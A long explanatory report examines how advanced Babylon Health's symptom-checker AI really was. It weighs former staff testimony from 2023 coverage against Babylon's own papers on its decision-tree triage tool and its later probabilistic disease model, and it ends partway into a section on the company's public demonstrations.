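# How advanced was Babylon Health's AI? What reporting after its 2023 collapse found

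## Babylon's collapse and the former staff who spoke afterwards

Babylon Health was a London company that offered patients video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that it described as artificial intelligence. Ali Parsa, who had worked at Goldman Sachs and then set up the private hospital company Circle, founded it in 2013. Its video consultation app followed in 2015. In 2017 Babylon opened GP at Hand, a general practice within Britain's National Health Service (NHS) whose patients saw doctors mainly through their phones. The chatbot was a symptom checker, which is software that asks users about their symptoms and suggests possible causes, where to seek care, or both. Because Babylon's app included both the chatbot and the video service, people often confused the two, but GP at Hand patients on video calls were talking to human doctors.

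According to *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), from the European start-up news site Sifted, Babylon raised $60 million in 2017 and $550 million in 2019, the latter still the largest round for any European digital health company. Other accounts put the 2019 round at $380 million. The larger figure may count money promised and the smaller one money paid in, but Sifted gives no breakdown. In October 2021 Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money from investors to buy a private business. The listing valued Babylon at $4.2 billion, or $3.5 billion according to Healthcare Dive (2023). Some investors pulled out just before the listing, leaving the company $300 million short. By 2022 American contracts supplied most of its $1.1 billion revenue, but it was still losing money, including $63.2 million in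 the first three months of 2023.

Babylon collapsed in stages, which is why published dates for its collapse differ. Babylon's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to the US securities regulator dated 7 August, announced that a rescue merger would not go ahead and that the company was leaving its core American business and seeking a buyer for the British one. Two days later a US subsidiary, Babylon Inc., filed the United States Bankruptcy Court's *Voluntary Petition for Non-Individuals Filing for Bankruptcy* (2023) in Delaware under Chapter 7, the procedure by which a company sells what it owns and closes. A second subsidiary filed the same day. In Britain, administrators from the restructuring firm Alvarez & Marsal took over the holding company, Babylon Group Holdings, on 30 August, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2023). They also took over Babylon Partners, the research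 and AI division, as Davies (2023) reported the next day in *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration*. Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, an academic study of Babylon's dealings with the NHS, dates the bankruptcy filing to 5 September, which the court petition and the official notice show is too late.

The American company eMed, which sells home testing kits, bought the British clinical business for £500,000, according to bankruptcy papers cited in HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023). The sale did not include GP at Hand, although Davies had listed it among the things sold. The administrators' press office told Telecare Aware, for its *Echoes of Theranos in Babylon Health*, that the practice belonged to a separate partnership of GPs that bought services from Babylon, so it never entered insolvency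 and could not be sold with the rest. Sifted reported at the time that Babylon Partners, part of the failed group, held the company's AI software, including the symptom checker and the triage tools.

Four terms are important in arguments about that software. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where, without naming the illness. Diagnosis means identifying the illness that causes the symptoms. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to go to hospital has triaged him. If it adds that he is probably having a heart attack, it has offered a diagnosis, which is a much larger claim. Machine learning means fitting a program's parameters to data instead of having a person write them by hand. Natural language processing is software that interprets ordinary written language, such as a user's typed description of a symptom. A product can use one of these techniques without the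 other, and a chatbot that interprets the word "headache" may then just look up a list of questions about headaches.

### The four reports

Within two months of the administration, former employees had described the inside of the company to MedCity News, WIRED, Sifted and The Sunday Times. The person who did most to start this was Hugh Harvey, a radiologist by training. The day after Babylon went under he posted a long thread on Twitter about his year there, and an American health-industry outlet interviewed him for MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’*, published in September 2023. (Holmes ran the blood-testing company Theranos and went to prison for fraud.)

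Harvey joined Babylon in late 2016 and left in late 2017. MedCity News describes him as a clinical AI researcher, while Sifted says he was head of "regulatory affairs in clinical artificial intelligence". Neither title suggests that he wrote the chatbot's software, though either job would have put him in close contact with the people who did. He now runs Hardian Health, a digital health consultancy, and told MedCity News that he does not consider himself a disgruntled former employee. He called his old colleagues well-meaning and hardworking, and blamed leaders for overselling their work.

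The article's other main source is David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist who never worked for Babylon. He began testing the chatbot in 2017 and posted dozens of screen recordings of what he considered dangerous advice, anonymously until February 2020. Babylon staff wrote to him over the years, and MedCity News reviewed some of their emails. One former employee told him the chatbot was "not AI at all". The emails add evidence from someone other than Harvey, but the writers' roles and dates of employment are missing. They also reached the reporter through Watkins, a determined critic of the company, and people who thought well of the software had little reason to write to him.

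Harvey appeared on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in 2020, according to Telecare Aware. Powell, without naming him, reports that the former head of regulatory affairs said on the programme that nobody had assessed how well the app worked. MedCity News is therefore wrong to contrast Watkins, who aired his doubts in public, with an employee who kept his to himself until the company had gone. Harvey is more credible because he made a similar complaint three years before the collapse, when Babylon was still growing and had the means to answer him.

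WIRED then published an article by Grace Browne that drew on three former employees. Harvey is again the main named source. Powell relies on these interviews for much of her account of work inside the company, including a description of the symptom checker's decision trees as "not very complex" and a designer's story of a colleague who slept in the office before a BBC interview. Harvey told MedCity News a similar story, saying the data scientists slept there for several nights before a BBC filming session. If he and the designer are describing the same episode, it is among the few points on which a second insider clearly supports him.

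Browne's article also treats GP at Hand as the symptom-checking app, but it was a doctors' practice, which Davies says served about 100,000 NHS patients. Confusing the two would wrongly suggest that software assessed all of those patients. Powell cites a finding that 55 per cent of GP at Hand's users in 2017 and 2018 had used the symptom checker, and that they did not think it replaced a consultation. Powell's and Telecare Aware's accounts also blur the distinction in places by describing the chatbot as part of GP at Hand.

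Sifted's 18 October article has the widest range of sources. Its reporter, Kai Nicol-Schwarz, spoke to nine former senior employees, many of whom had worked directly with Parsa. Only Harvey gave his name. Sifted identifies the others only by seniority ("former senior leader", "former senior employee"), without dates or departments, so readers cannot tell whether a source was an engineer or a head of sales.

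The eight unnamed sources mostly discuss the business, including contracts that lost money, a rushed expansion into the United States, and meetings in which Parsa allegedly humiliated staff. The article relies chiefly on Harvey for its account of how the chatbot was built. Some of the eight also discuss the technology, and their brief accounts matter because they cover the period after Harvey left. A former employee recalled that after a 2018 deal with the insurer Prudential to offer the app in several Asian countries, Babylon had to hire scores of local doctors to enter medical data into the chatbot. Another said that the symptom checker did not pass on what patients told it, so if a patient reported smoking, that information never reached a separate Babylon tool for showing how habits affect the risk of disease. Two more disputed a demonstration that Parsa gave in 2018.

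The Sunday Times seems to have published last. Cain O'Mahony, in a commentary for the left-wing site Left Horizons, dates its investigation to 29 October, eleven days after Sifted's. Harvey is again the main named insider. Danny Fortson, the paper's technology correspondent, interviewed him at length for a Times Tech podcast episode, *One doctor's experience inside Babylon Health*. They discussed his first look at the company's "artificial intelligence", the separation between its teams and the difficulty of building a medical chatbot at all. O'Mahony quotes two remarks by former employees from the newspaper without naming the speakers. One is about young patients who kept booking appointments, which concerns the video service rather than the AI. The other describes decision trees that doctors wrote and put into an Excel spreadsheet. It is so close to what Harvey told MedCity News and Sifted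 that he may well be the speaker.

### How far the testimony reaches

Four articles in respected outlets describe Babylon as an AI company with very little AI. On the central question of how the chatbot worked, they are closer to one named man's account repeated four times than to four separate confirmations. Anonymous sources give that account scattered support, but nobody outside the newsrooms can tell how many of them there were. The same former employee could have written to Watkins in 2018 and talked to WIRED in September and Sifted in October, and would then appear in print as three people.

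Harvey's direct knowledge of Babylon also ends with his departure, which came before the 2018 publicity about a medical exam, the $550 million round and the hiring that followed it, which took Babylon from 705 employees at the end of 2018 to a peak of 1,700 in the summer of 2022. Telecare Aware's editor pointed out in 2023 that the accounts rest on experience from some years earlier and that Babylon could have built something reliable since, although she doubted that it had. Harvey saw for himself what he describes finding on arrival in late 2016, but when he tells Sifted that the technology "ended up never working", he is judging nearly six years that he watched from outside. He acknowledges some of these limits, and told MedCity News that he had not sat in on the early negotiations with customers and was not sure why Babylon later took down its material about the exam.

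Harvey is also more measured than some of the reporting about him. MedCity News says that he and Watkins both believe many employees knew the AI engine was "a sham". In his direct quotes, Harvey says that Babylon's managers told him at his interview that the engine was unfinished, that it contained no artificial intelligence when he started, and that a team was already building something more ambitious. He describes a company selling a product that was far from finished. That is a serious charge, but it differs from Watkins's charge that Babylon knowingly released a dangerous device and lied about it.

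Watkins blames non-disclosure agreements for the fact that so few other former staff gave their names. He told MedCity News that employees feared legal action and would otherwise have spoken openly in 2018. As an outsider, he is reporting what staff told him or what he inferred, and Harvey's appearance on *Newsnight* shows that at least one of them was able to speak out. Still, fear of a lawsuit is a plausible reason to stay anonymous, and that fear could outlast the company. The agreements would also have discouraged engineers who could have defended the later software in detail, so the silence may have hidden praise as well as criticism.

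Babylon's side is missing from the 2023 coverage. MedCity News called and emailed the company and messaged Parsa on LinkedIn, and Sifted repeatedly emailed and phoned both. Neither replied. By then the firm was in liquidation in the US and administration in the UK, and it may have had no press staff left, so it would be unfair to treat the silence as an admission. Parsa later gave his account of the rise and fall in *Ali Parsa* (2025), a podcast interview of almost two hours, while promoting his new company, Quadrivia, which makes an AI health assistant.

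The largest gap in this reporting is direct evidence about the software. MedCity News worked from interviews and emails, and Sifted from interviews. Neither describes a reporter examining the code, opening one of the spreadsheets or running the later model. Powell presents WIRED's material as interviews too, and the Sunday Times passages that O'Mahony quotes are also recollections. Watkins's recordings show the chatbot operating and are good evidence that it gave bad advice, but they cannot show why, because a badly written list of questions and a badly fitted statistical model can each lead a chatbot to tell a patient having a heart attack to stay at home.

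## Decision trees written by doctors: the early symptom checker

A decision tree is a fixed set of questions, written in advance by a doctor, in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prewritten outcome. In an invented tree for headache, the first question is whether the pain came on suddenly and reached its worst within a minute or so. A yes ends the session with advice to go to hospital, because bleeding around the brain can start that way. A no leads to a question about fever with a stiff neck, and a yes to that also leads to advice to go to hospital, because of possible meningitis. After a second no, the last question is how long the headaches have been going on. If the answer is more than two weeks, the advice is to see a GP, and if it is less, the advice is to rest and take a painkiller.

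Such a program learns nothing from data, but it can still be useful. The doctors who write it already know which symptoms are dangerous, and the tree applies their knowledge consistently at any hour. It also needs no patient records. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019), an investigation of Babylon, pointed out that machine learning needs large amounts of relevant health data that can be hard to get. If a tree gives bad advice, someone can find the faulty branch and rewrite it. But a tree covers only what its doctors thought of, so a patient with an unusual mixture of symptoms may fit none of the branches.

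### What Harvey found

Harvey downloaded the app before his job interview. He told MedCity News that Babylon was selling it as "an AI-driven triaging system for patients to use", but when he started work in late 2016 he found "just decision trees within spreadsheets". He told Sifted that the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. ("Junior doctor" then covered every British hospital doctor below consultant, including some with years of experience.) According to the WIRED interviews that Powell cites, the pathways dealt with separate areas of the body.

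The only AI Harvey recalls was a little natural language processing at the start of the chat. If a user typed that she had a headache, the software would pick out the head and open the pathways for it. It could do the same for a nose, "but that was about it".

A former member of Babylon's AI team questioned part of this, telling WIRED that Harvey had probably seen spreadsheets for simplicity, which would mean that the working software looked different. This is plausible, because a spreadsheet can hold a decision tree, with a row for each answer and a column for where it leads, and doctors can correct it without knowing how to program. Engineers could then turn it into code for the app. But the former team member did not think the decision tree model was sophisticated either, so the two disagreed mostly about the file format.

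Harvey also presented the trees as a stopgap. He likened the version he found to a minimum viable product, the bare first release that a start-up improves later. A more ambitious engine, a probabilistic model, was already under way.

### Babylon's own description

A few months before Harvey joined, Babylon published *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016), an account of its triage tool, "babylon check". The paper is better evidence of the tool's design than anyone's memory seven years later. All six authors, including Parsa, gave Babylon as their affiliation, so they had no motive to make the software sound cruder than it was.

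Users chose a part of the body and then answered multiple-choice questions. The paper mentions no typing or language processing, so the feature Harvey remembers probably came later. It served much the same purpose as choosing "head" from a menu.

Middleton and colleagues used a sequence of small trees, with rules for combining the answers, because a single tree with an outcome at the end of every path would grow exponentially. Ten questions with four answers each already give more than a million paths. Some answers led straight to an outcome, such as "go to A&E" (the hospital emergency department). Others raised or lowered a running score of "clinical worry". A "trigger" took effect only when several conditions were met at once, such as chest pain with shortness of breath, or a score above some limit in a user of a certain age. An "exempt" removed an outcome from the list of possible outcomes,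 such as advice to stay at home when the user had an alarming symptom. At the end, the software showed the most urgent outcome still on the list.

To illustrate with invented numbers, three days of pain in the headache example might add one point and vomiting two, and a trigger would send anyone who scored five or more to a GP. A seizure would send the patient to A&E whatever the score, because it is what doctors call a red flag, a sign serious enough to decide the advice on its own.

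Doctors chose the questions. For each body part, they listed the common or important conditions, grouped them by where the patient should go, and looked for the question that best separated the emergencies from everything else. They then did the same within each group. Middleton and colleagues compare this to training decision trees in machine learning, where an algorithm chooses the questions by measuring how well each one divides a set of recorded cases. Powell's footnote describes decision trees as systems that infer their rules from data, which is true of the machine learning kind but not of the one Babylon built.

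The scores for less urgent cases are harder to classify. According to the paper, medical experts set the starting values by intuition and an "iterative optimization scheme" then improved them, but the details are left out. If an algorithm fitted the scores to test cases, that would be a modest form of machine learning. Doctors may equally have adjusted the points by hand after each round of testing, which is the only kind of improvement the paper describes at any length. GPs, emergency consultants and pharmacists tried out the pathways in stages, and a core clinical team at Babylon agreed on the changes, so more senior people checked the work than Harvey's mention of junior doctors might suggest.

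The developers built it this way so that every piece of advice could be traced. If the app told someone with a sprained ankle to rest at home, it should be easy to find out why, and on whose authority. They also limited the tool to triage because they thought a list of frightening diseases makes people anxious without telling them what to do.

### Selling the trees as AI

Babylon launched this tool as the first AI that could triage patients, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health launches new AI triage tool* (2016). At a demonstration in Babylon's London offices, a professor of primary care pretended to have a sore ear and then a sore arm. A nurse suggested seeing a pharmacist about the ear, and a doctor suggested seeing a GP about the arm within two weeks. Both times the app told him to see a GP within hours. Parsa said all the advice was safe, and later called the software "superior"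 to clinicians. The doctor who took part disagreed, and thought the app erred slightly towards caution.

Parsa had made larger claims while the app was still in testing. In MIT Technology Review's *The artificially intelligent doctor will hear you now*, he said it could analyse "hundreds of millions of combinations of symptoms" in real time. A hand-written questionnaire can also cover that many. Twelve questions with five possible answers each, about the length of a babylon check session, allow 244 million combinations. When Babylon opened its NHS practice, GP at Hand, the following year, the launch document contrasted triage by receptionists with triage by "state-of-the-art artificial intelligence".

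Computer scientists have long counted expert systems, programs that apply rules hand-written by experts, as a branch of AI, so babylon check qualified as AI in that sense. But few people who read about a "state-of-the-art" system in 2017 would have pictured a questionnaire, and Babylon did little to correct them. Powell found that the company's material and the press coverage used "AI" inconsistently, sometimes for decision tree software and sometimes for anything automated.

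The vagueness has also caused confusion in later research. Ilicki's 2022 systematic review, *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, lists the 2016 tool as combining natural language processing with a Bayesian (probabilistic) model, but cites Babylon's 2018 paper about the tool's successor. The 2016 paper describes neither technique.

### The test on 102 vignettes

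Parsa based the word "superior" on a test that Middleton and colleagues report in the same paper. A Babylon medical employee who had not helped to develop the tool wrote 102 vignettes, or descriptions of invented patients. Actors played these patients in mock consultations with 12 doctors and 17 nurses, then entered the same symptoms in the app. Three expert clinicians voted on whether each patient should look after themselves, see a GP or go to A&E. The case counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

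| | Right level of care | Emergencies sent to A&E | Others sent to A&E needlessly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babylon check | 88.2% | 17 of 17 | 7 | 1 min 7 s |
| Doctors | 77.5% | 14 of 17 | 8 | 3 min 12 s |
| Nurses | 73.5% | 14 of 17 | 9 | 2 min 27 s |

The paper's text gives a figure of 75.5% for the doctors, but its detailed results add up to 77.5%. The 90.2% that Parsa gave Digital Health News for the app comes from a separate run in which a medical expert, not an actor, entered the symptoms. He was therefore comparing the software under ideal conditions with clinicians who had to question an actor. He also spoke of 20 nurses and 15 junior doctors, more than the paper records.

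The app did well on these vignettes, so hand-written rules can evidently handle this kind of test. The most important safety result, that the app missed no emergencies, rests on only 17 cases. A tool that missed one emergency in ten would still get all 17 right about one time in six. The authors also suspect that some of the clinicians' unsafe advice came from actors straying from the script.

Critics focused on how this exercise differed from real use. McCartney (2017), in *Babylon*, a GP's notes for a BBC radio programme, objected that the vignettes were unpublished and the app had not been tested in real life. A critic quoted by Hammond (2017), in *Private Eye Medicine Balls 1455 October 6 2017*, called the study a simulation rather than a trial. Unlike an actor with a script, a frightened patient may not know which symptoms belong to the case, and may leave out the important one or pick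 the wrong body part at the start.

In 2017, Hamish Fraser, a health informatics researcher, helped Wired's British edition test several symptom checkers. He told Undark that Babylon's was the worst at identifying common illnesses such as asthma and shingles. But the test measured diagnosis, which the 2016 design had deliberately avoided.

Babylon's claims about its test still helped to support a trial of the symptom checker in NHS 111, the telephone line for non-emergency medical advice, according to IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*. Digital Health News thought the trial app was probably based on the 2016 tool. The NHS first checked the app against serious incidents reported in the pilot area. The app triaged all of them appropriately, but IE University could find no published details of the check.

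### What "manual work" meant

Doctors wrote the pathways beforehand, and the software then ran without them. Descriptions of Babylon's AI as manual work can suggest that people were secretly typing the chatbot's replies, but none of the four 2023 reports appears to allege this. Such claims are easy to make about a failed AI company and are sometimes wrong. In *The Pulse #137*, Orosz (2025) withdrew his own earlier report that the start-up Builder.ai had used 700 engineers to impersonate its AI.

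Babylon needed more work from doctors when it expanded abroad. The Prudential deal was worth $100 million, and a former senior employee told Sifted that the company had underestimated the work of translating the app into several languages per country. Babylon also needed scores of local doctors to adapt the medical content, because a headache with a fever may mean a cold in Britain but could be dengue, a potentially fatal mosquito-borne infection, in South East Asia.

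Sifted does not specify what data the doctors entered into the chatbot. By 2018 Babylon was moving to its probabilistic model, so they may have been estimating how common diseases were as well as writing or correcting questions. An anonymous email reviewed by MedCity News also mentions "subjective input by local doctors", and may refer to the same project. Software is cheap to expand if the same program works everywhere, but in either case this one needed a new group of doctors for each region, and that cost undercut the business plan.

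### Products that did not fit together

Some of the problems staff described had little to do with AI. Former employees recalled Babylon building three incompatible versions at once, so engineers solved the same problems several times and could not easily reuse one another's work. Harvey told MedCity News that the business side seemed almost a separate company, discussing different products from the ones his colleagues were making. He wondered how it could sell features that nobody had built or even planned.

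The symptom checker never passed patients' answers about smoking to the tool for lifestyle risks. Doing so would have required a patient record that both products could read, which is routine software engineering. In 2016 Middleton and colleagues had set a target of 10 to 12 questions per session because users lose patience, and repeating questions they have already answered uses up some of that patience.

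The former senior employee who gave Sifted the smoking example blamed separate teams for building their tools without guidance on how each would affect the rest of the platform. Although the technology improved over the years, the employee said, it never came close to making a tangible difference to healthcare, "but we thought we had so much money we could make it work eventually".

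## The probabilistic model that followed, and whether it was machine learning

Harvey told Sifted that in 2017 Babylon started building a replacement for the decision trees. It was a probabilistic graphical model, a network that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities. Software can use the network to calculate the likely causes of what a patient reports. Unlike a decision tree, it can handle combinations of symptoms that nobody anticipated, provided each symptom is in the network.

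Babylon's researchers published two descriptions of the design. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) briefly outlined it alongside a test of the system. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) reported the same test in a journal, with a fuller outline.

### How the model worked

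The network has three layers, with risk factors such as smoking at the top, diseases in the middle and symptoms at the bottom. Links run from risk factors to the diseases they make more likely, and from diseases to the symptoms they cause. Most items are either present or absent, but a few, such as how long a symptom has lasted, can take more than two values. Medical experts decided which items to link. The 2018 version covered most conditions that British GPs see, but left out skin conditions, pregnancy and childhood illness.

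The network also needs a prior probability for each disease and risk factor, which is how likely a patient is to have it before reporting anything. Babylon took many of its priors from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates rates of disease by age, sex and region. Babylon's epidemiologists added figures from published research, and medical experts supplied further estimates. Staff could change the rates for each country. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, told Undark this was necessary in a model meant for use around the world.

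Finally, the network needs a figure for how often each disease causes each of its symptoms. Babylon got these figures by expert elicitation, asking specialists to estimate them instead of measuring them in data. A doctor might estimate, for example, how many of every hundred people with migraine feel nauseous. According to Baker and colleagues, several medical experts gave their estimates independently.

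Patients can have more than one disease, which can greatly increase the number of probabilities a model needs. If ten diseases can cause a headache, a patient may have any of 1,024 combinations of them, and a complete table would need a separate headache probability for each. Babylon avoided this with the noisy-OR assumption, under which each disease causes a symptom independently of the others. The symptom appears if at least one disease causes it, so the model needs only one probability per disease, or ten in all. Suppose one disease causes headaches 90% of the time and another 20%. A patient with both has no headache only if neither disease causes one, which happens 8% of the time (10% × 80%), so the chance of a headache is 92%.

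The assumption makes large networks manageable, but it is a simplification. Richens, Lee and Johri, who used the same kind of network at Babylon, pointed out in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020) that a disease in such a model can never suppress a symptom. In real patients, a condition that slows the heart may hide the racing pulse that another illness would have caused.

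### An invented example

Suppose only two diseases, A and B, cause a certain symptom. A has a prior of 1% and causes the symptom 90% of the time. B has a prior of 10% and causes it 20% of the time. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 have A and 10,000 have B, including 100 who have both. The symptom appears in 902 of the people with A and in 1,980 of those who have only B. The probability that someone who reports the symptom has A is therefore 902 in 2,882, or about 31%. This reasoning from symptoms back to causes is Bayesian inference.

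If the doctor had estimated that B causes the symptom in 5% of cases instead of 20%, only 495 people with B alone would have the symptom. The probability of A would rise to about 65%, even though nothing about the patient or disease A had changed. One doctor could easily estimate 20% and another 5% if neither had ever counted how often B causes the symptom.

Babylon's software used the probabilities to choose the triage advice with the least expected harm. For each option, it multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm that a patient with that disease would suffer, and added up the results. It also added a penalty to the more urgent options, because otherwise it would send far too many people to hospital. In the invented case, B is harmless, while A does 100 points of harm if the patient stays at home, 25 if she sees a GP and none if she goes to A&E. The penalty is 3 points for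 a GP visit and 15 for A&E.

| Doctor's estimate for B | Probability of A | Stay at home | See a GP | Go to A&E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 31 | **11** | 15 |
| 5% | 65% | 65 | 19 | **15** |

The advice is the option with the lowest total, shown in bold. Changing one estimate about a harmless disease switches the advice from seeing a GP to going to the emergency department.

In a real session, the software asked about the further symptoms that would do most to confirm or rule out possible diseases. The extra answers could outweigh one poor estimate. The software chose one of six options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. It also showed the patient a list of possible causes, leaving out any that fell below a threshold based on how likely and serious they were.

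Babylon also kept the idea of red flags from the 2016 questionnaire. Fixed rules determined the advice for certain combinations of symptoms, regardless of the probabilities.

A case that Watkins posted in September 2019 suggests that neither the calculation nor the rules fully protected patients. According to Undark, he told the chatbot about a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. It suggested depression or a panic attack for a woman, but for a man it also listed serious heart problems as possible causes and advised going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance. Different disease rates for men and women could produce this gap by pushing heart disease below the threshold for women, although Undark did not establish the cause. A red-flag rule for chest pain with nausea would have given both patients the same urgent advice. Babylon acknowledged that bias in healthcare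 was a problem but defended the symptom checker's performance.

### What former staff said about the numbers

Harvey recalled answering thousands of probability questions for the model. The number is plausible, since *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (2018), another Babylon paper, describes a medical network of more than 1,000 items. He also told Sifted that doctors were still entering the probabilities by hand. Babylon had made this public in June 2018, five years before it collapsed, when Razzaki and colleagues reported that its symptom probabilities came from medical experts.

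The former employee who told Watkins that the chatbot was "not AI at all" made a more serious complaint in the same email, which MedCity News reviewed. The email named the probabilistic model, so the former employee was describing the newer system, not the spreadsheets that Harvey found in 2016. The former employee claimed that most of the model's data was "very poorly derived" from local doctors' opinions, and that the "deviation" was so extreme that no reliable statistical model could use the data. This probably means that the doctors' estimates were too far apart.

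Asking experts for estimates is a reasonable way to build a model when good data does not exist, and an experienced specialist may know things about a rare disease that hospital records do not show. How well it worked for Babylon depends on how many doctors answered each question, how much they disagreed and how Babylon combined their answers. Neither design section includes these details, so the papers cannot be used to refute the email. But an anonymous email without figures is weak evidence that the estimates were useless.

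To find bad estimates, Babylon tested the model on case vignettes written by doctors. When the model did poorly on one, doctors and scientists looked for the part of the network responsible. This should have caught many errors, but it was less likely to catch a mistaken belief that doctors share, because doctors wrote both the estimates and the test cases.

A source for The Sunday Times complained about unusable health data, and Babylon's researchers described a similar problem. In *Learning medical triage from clinicians using Deep Q-Learning* (2020), Buchard, Bouvier and colleagues suggested that few triage systems learn from data because detailed, clean health records are scarce. Richens and colleagues tested their work on vignettes partly because the diagnosis in a patient's record may be wrong. Missing or unreliable records would explain why Babylon relied so much on doctors' estimates.

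### An AI system with a little machine learning

The former employee's phrase "not AI at all" is wrong as a description of the method. Networks of this kind are an established branch of AI, and Richens and colleagues trace theirs to INTERNIST-1, Quick Medical Reference and PATHFINDER, diagnostic programs described in research from the 1980s and early 1990s. Whether the system was machine learning is harder to answer, because its parts differ.

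| Part of the system | Source of its content | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Links between risk factors, diseases and symptoms | Medical experts | No |
| Rates of diseases and risk factors | Published statistics, with some expert estimates | No, staff entered them |
| How often diseases cause symptoms | Doctors' estimates | No |
| Red-flag rules | Fixed rules | No |
| Costs used in triage | Simulated and real cases | Yes |
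| Thresholds for showing a disease | Training vignettes | Tuned on invented cases |
| Fast approximate inference | Examples generated by the model itself | Yes, but not from patients |
| Interpreting typed messages | Deep learning, according to Undark | Yes |

Most of the medical knowledge is in the first three rows. The disease rates came from data, but epidemiologists had already worked them out and Babylon's staff put them into the model. The triage costs are the clearest example of learning from real cases. Baker and colleagues do not say how many real cases there were or where they came from, so it is hard to tell how much patients' experience influenced the advice.

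The faster inference did use machine learning, but it added no medical knowledge. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no items has far too many combinations for a computer to check, so the software has to estimate its answers from random samples. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, used the probabilistic model to generate invented patients, hid some of the facts about each one, and trained a neural network to predict the missing facts. With these predictions guiding the sampling, 250,000 samples gave better estimates than 2 million had given without them. But the neural network learned only from patients that the model had invented, so it also learned any errors in the doctors' estimates used in that model.

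Babylon's researchers also used the term "machine learning" loosely. Richens and colleagues put it in the title of their 2020 paper, but doctors and epidemiologists had supplied the numbers in the disease model, and the paper's main advance was a new way of calculating diagnoses from it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation finds the diseases a patient probably has, while theirs estimated how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a given disease were cured. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients but is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, so a good doctor would suggest something like angina. The new calculation raised accuracy on vignettes from 72.5% to 77.3% without changing the disease model.

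This original result, published in *Nature Communications*, is evidence that Babylon employed capable researchers. The paper at first reported no competing interests. *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) released the code and corrected the declaration to say that all three authors were Babylon employees.

### What reached the app

Some of the methods Babylon published may never have reached patients. In June 2018 Razzaki and colleagues wrote that Babylon had not yet released the model they were testing, but in March 2020 Buchard and colleagues referred to the "PGM model in production at Babylon Health" (PGM stands for probabilistic graphical model). The company therefore put a model of this kind into use after Harvey had left. Watkins's recordings from 2017 probably show the older decision trees, so they are poor evidence about the later system.

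The new calculation is less likely to have been in the app. In a note to their 2019 preprint, *Counterfactual diagnosis*, Richens, Lee and Johri explained that the model they tested was not the one Babylon was then using. Baker and colleagues used ordinary Bayesian inference in their study and mentioned the newer method only as one that could work with the same network.

Buchard and colleagues came closest to replacing the doctors' estimates with machine learning. They collected 1,374 vignettes describing invented patients and asked doctors how urgently each patient needed care. Their program received one fact about a patient at a time, and after each it could either request another or choose one of four levels of urgency. In training, it earned a higher reward for choices that more of the doctors had made, and it learned when it had enough information to decide. It matched the doctors' decisions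 in 85% of cases. This was machine learning, although the program learned from doctors' opinions of invented patients and not from what happened to real ones. The researchers presented it as a tool that health services could use, but did not report that Babylon had put it in the app.

The phrase "knowledge graph" is another source of confusion. Undark reported that the symptom checker relied on one with millions of data points from hundreds of medical sources, which sounds much larger than a network of about 1,000 items. *Babylon Health's Medical Knowledge Graph* (Schulz, Juric and colleagues, 2019) describes a store of medical knowledge that several of the company's services shared. The larger figure probably refers to this store, most of which would not have been used directly to calculate probabilities.

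### Would more patient data have improved it?

Babylon and its investors also claimed that the product would improve as more people used it. Innovations in Healthcare's undated *Babylon Innovator Profile* attributes progress in the company's machine learning research partly to "continual learning from our own users". Vostok New Ventures, a Swedish investor in Babylon, argued in 2020 that the company with the most data would make the best diagnoses, which would attract more customers and bring in more data. By that reasoning, rapid expansion would improve the medicine as well as win customers.

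The best evidence against the claim comes from the sociologist David Kampmann's study of Babylon, *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence*. The study draws on 81 interviews with investors, doctors, health executives and others, and on fieldwork between 2018 and 2022. Kampmann found that Babylon could not improve the quality and reliability of the AI's output simply by feeding in more health and patient data. The company hired hundreds of engineers and health experts in 2018 and 2019 to work on this problem, but in his view never solved it.

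Kampmann cites only two of his interviews for this finding, so it has less support than readers might assume from the total number of interviews. One took place at Babylon's London office in February 2020, and the other was in March 2019 with an academic who had published a review of the symptom checker. The academic told him that the company's claims "were just a lie", so was not a neutral source. Both interviews took place more than three years before the collapse, and Babylon could have made progress after them.

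Even so, the published design supports Kampmann's conclusion. Doctors supplied the symptom probabilities, so more chatbot sessions would not have changed them unless Babylon built a way to learn from those sessions. Babylon would also have needed to know what was wrong with each patient, and someone who types in a headache and closes the app never reveals whether it was a migraine. GP at Hand could have supplied some diagnoses, but only for patients who then saw one of its doctors. In the same year that Vostok praised the value of data, Baker and colleagues considered it an advantage that their model did not depend solely on patient datasets, which can be biased towards one population.

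More data can also repeat the same error. Richens and colleagues cite a study of patients hospitalized with pneumonia, in which those who also had asthma were less likely to die because doctors treated them more aggressively. A program trained on these records would treat asthma as protection against pneumonia, when it actually raises the risk, and more records from the same hospitals would not correct the error.

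## What Babylon showed and told the public, compared with the staff accounts

Most people learned about Babylon's software from television, newspaper headlines and the company's own events rather than its technical papers. Several former employees complained about this publicity, and Babylon's own documents show whether some of their complaints were right.

### Two demonstrations

During Harvey's year at the company, a BBC crew came to film the new AI engine. Harvey told MedCity News that the engine had no interface fit to show, often froze and was not always accurate. So the team spent several nights building "this big, flashy-looking thing" solely for the filming. Harvey said the engine was "jury-rigged to look more accurate" than it was, and that the version on television was nothing like the real product.

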